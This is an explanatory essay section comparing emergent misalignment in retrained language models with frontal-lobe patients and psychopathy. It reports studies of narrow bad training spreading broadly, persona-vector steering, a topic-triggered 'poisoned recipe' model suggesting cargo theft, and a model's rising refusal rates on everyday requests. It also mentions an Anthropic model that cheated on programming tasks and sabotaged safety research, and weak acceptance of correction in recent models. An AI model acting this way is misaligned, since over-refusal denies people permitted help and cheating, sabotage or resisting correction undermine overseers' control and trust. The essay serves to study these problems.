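Four models behaved clearly worse while their capability scores changed by less than two points. When the researchers trained the models on the same questions with good answers, their conduct hardly changed, so the bad answers must have caused the shift. This is better evidence than any single patient provides that values can fail while capabilities hold, because the researchers measured both before and after training and didn't pick out striking cases.

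It has weaknesses, though. In six of the models, the share of answers that made sense fell by 11 to 27 points, and the researchers ignored incoherent answers when they scored conduct. Their list of bad behaviours also includes stating falsehoods, which can come from ignorance. The capability tests, like IQ tests, consist of short problems set by someone else. EVR passed tests like that but couldn't run his life, so a retrained model might also do well on them and fail at a long project.

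A single score for misalignment can mislead in the same way as a total score on Hare's checklist. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of retrained models that gave bad answers equally often on the eight questions from Betley's original study. In 68% of these pairs, the two models' shifts on at least one kind of behaviour differed by more than 0.2. Averaged over the eight models, retraining on insecure code produced no bad answers to Betley's questions but increased discrimination by 0.18. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also describes the effect as broad but uneven.

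### Turning a trait up or down

Researchers can also change a model's character without retraining it. When a language model produces an answer, its internal units become active in patterns that researchers can record as long lists of numbers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how to find a "persona vector", the pattern that goes with a trait such as flattery:

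persona vector = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

Adding this pattern to the model's activity while it answers strengthens the trait, and subtracting the pattern weakens it. Researchers can also watch for the pattern as a warning sign. Evans compares the pattern to a dial, but cautions that being able to turn the dial doesn't mean anyone understands everything the model has learned about a concept such as evil.

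Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, used a related method to strengthen a few internal features connected with manipulation and rule-breaking in Llama-3.3-70B. On psychological questionnaires scored from 1 to 5, the model's callousness then rose from 1.8 to 3.7, while its score for understanding other people's feelings fell only from 3.9 to 3.5. It also became more willing to exploit people in short scenarios, but no more willing to deceive them. The questionnaire results look much like the contrast between affective and cognitive empathy in callous boys.

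The likeness is weaker than it looks. On the questionnaire, the model rated its own understanding of feelings, an ability that people judge poorly in themselves. The result for deception is doubtful too. When Berg and Lulla instead told the model to play a Machiavellian character, it chose almost the most ruthless option in every scenario, yet its answers on their main deception test didn't change at all. A test that an openly ruthless character passes may not measure deception well. Berg and Lulla didn't test general capability, but when they strengthened five features instead of three, the model failed to give usable answers to three quarters of the scenarios.

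Lulla and colleagues gave 318 people questionnaires and tasks on psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, and found that taking pleasure in others' suffering was central to all three. They then trained language models on answers to as few as 36 questionnaire items. The models' behaviour also shifted on other tests, in ways that resembled the human results.

### How retraining differs from brain damage

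A retrained model differs from a patient like EVR because his surgeon removed tissue, and retraining doesn't have to remove anything. Evans's team trained a model on recipes that were normal unless they contained fish or seafood, in which case they included something poisonous. When asked how to make money quickly, the model sensibly suggested freelancing, but when asked how to do so in the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. The model could still behave well, but whether it did depended on the topic. No one has described a patient with frontal damage whose conduct depends on the topic in this way.

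Evans thinks emergent misalignment happens because the model has taken on the role of a bad person. Nothing similar happened to these patients either; EVR, for example, never became malicious.

Models are also trained on a great deal of scientific and fictional writing about psychopaths. After further training on a few callous answers, a model may reproduce a psychopath's other traits from that writing. A match with the human profile therefore doesn't show that callousness has the same structure in brains and in machines.

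Brain damage also has a location, which gives neurologists a clue to what the damaged tissue did, whereas retraining can change connections throughout a network. Zhang and colleagues found that retraining shifted a model's internal activity in similar ways for the training questions and for unrelated ones, so the same changes may affect both. As with Plaut's reading network, a model's conduct can change separately from its skills even if no part of the model is reserved for conduct.

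### When good conduct spreads

If a little bad training can make a model broadly worse, a little good training might also improve it broadly. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward. For 5% of the training, they used realistic conversations in areas such as medicine, law and engineering, and rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and caution about risks. A comparison model had the same amount of training without these conversations.

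The first model did better on 44 of 53 other tests of good conduct, by about nine percentage points on average. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model did significantly worse on three. In a stricter experiment, a second model's special conversations were all about health, and it still improved on 17 of 19 tests on other subjects. On programming tasks that tempt a model to cheat, for example, it scored 0.40 for honesty, while the comparison model scored 0.14.

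The researchers also ran a version that used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness. Conduct didn't improve significantly on any of the ten tests they checked. The comparison supports Byrnes's view that the reward matters as well as the data, but it also shows that developers can find a reward that works, at least for models like these.

The model's capabilities didn't decline. It answered 76% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, compared with 72% for the comparison model, and solved 31% of a set of realistic software problems, compared with 23%. It also did slightly better in competition mathematics and at following instructions, but those differences could be due to chance. So its conduct and some of its abilities improved together. Some of what the researchers rewarded, such as admitting uncertainty and planning for what could go wrong, may simply be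 good thinking.

The model also became more cautious, refusing 24% of requests in the conduct tests, compared with 13% for the comparison model, and 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5%. Refusals don't explain most of the improvement, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only questions both models answered.

Jagadeesh and colleagues then trained a model with the good traits to give bad medical advice. Its scores on three broader tests of conduct fell by 0.10 on average, while another model's fell by 0.36. This suggests that good values can become harder to dislodge. But the other model had had no reinforcement learning, so any long course of it might have had the same effect.

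Evans expects the effects of good training to spread much as those of bad training do, but he told Qureshi that good behaviour is harder to achieve, because a model can be bad in many ways, while developers want a very particular kind of good behaviour nearly every time. If a billion people use a chatbot every month, even one seriously bad answer in a thousand could hurt many of them.

The effect of greater capability is less clear. Evans says that larger models can also develop emergent misalignment, and that they can do more damage when it occurs. Anthropic trained a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks, and when the company tested it on real code, it sabotaged safety research. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's size and how badly narrow training affected it. The two newest models changed least, but the training may have had little effect of any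 kind on one of them, Qwen3.8-27B, because of how it is built.

OpenAI's models offer some encouragement. Jagadeesh and colleagues report that scores for good traits rose from o3 to GPT-5 and again to GPT-5.5, while the models were becoming more capable. But OpenAI's developers were working to improve conduct throughout, and people could still correct or withdraw a model that misbehaved. Recent models also remained relatively weak at accepting correction, the trait that would matter most if their other values turned out to be wrong.
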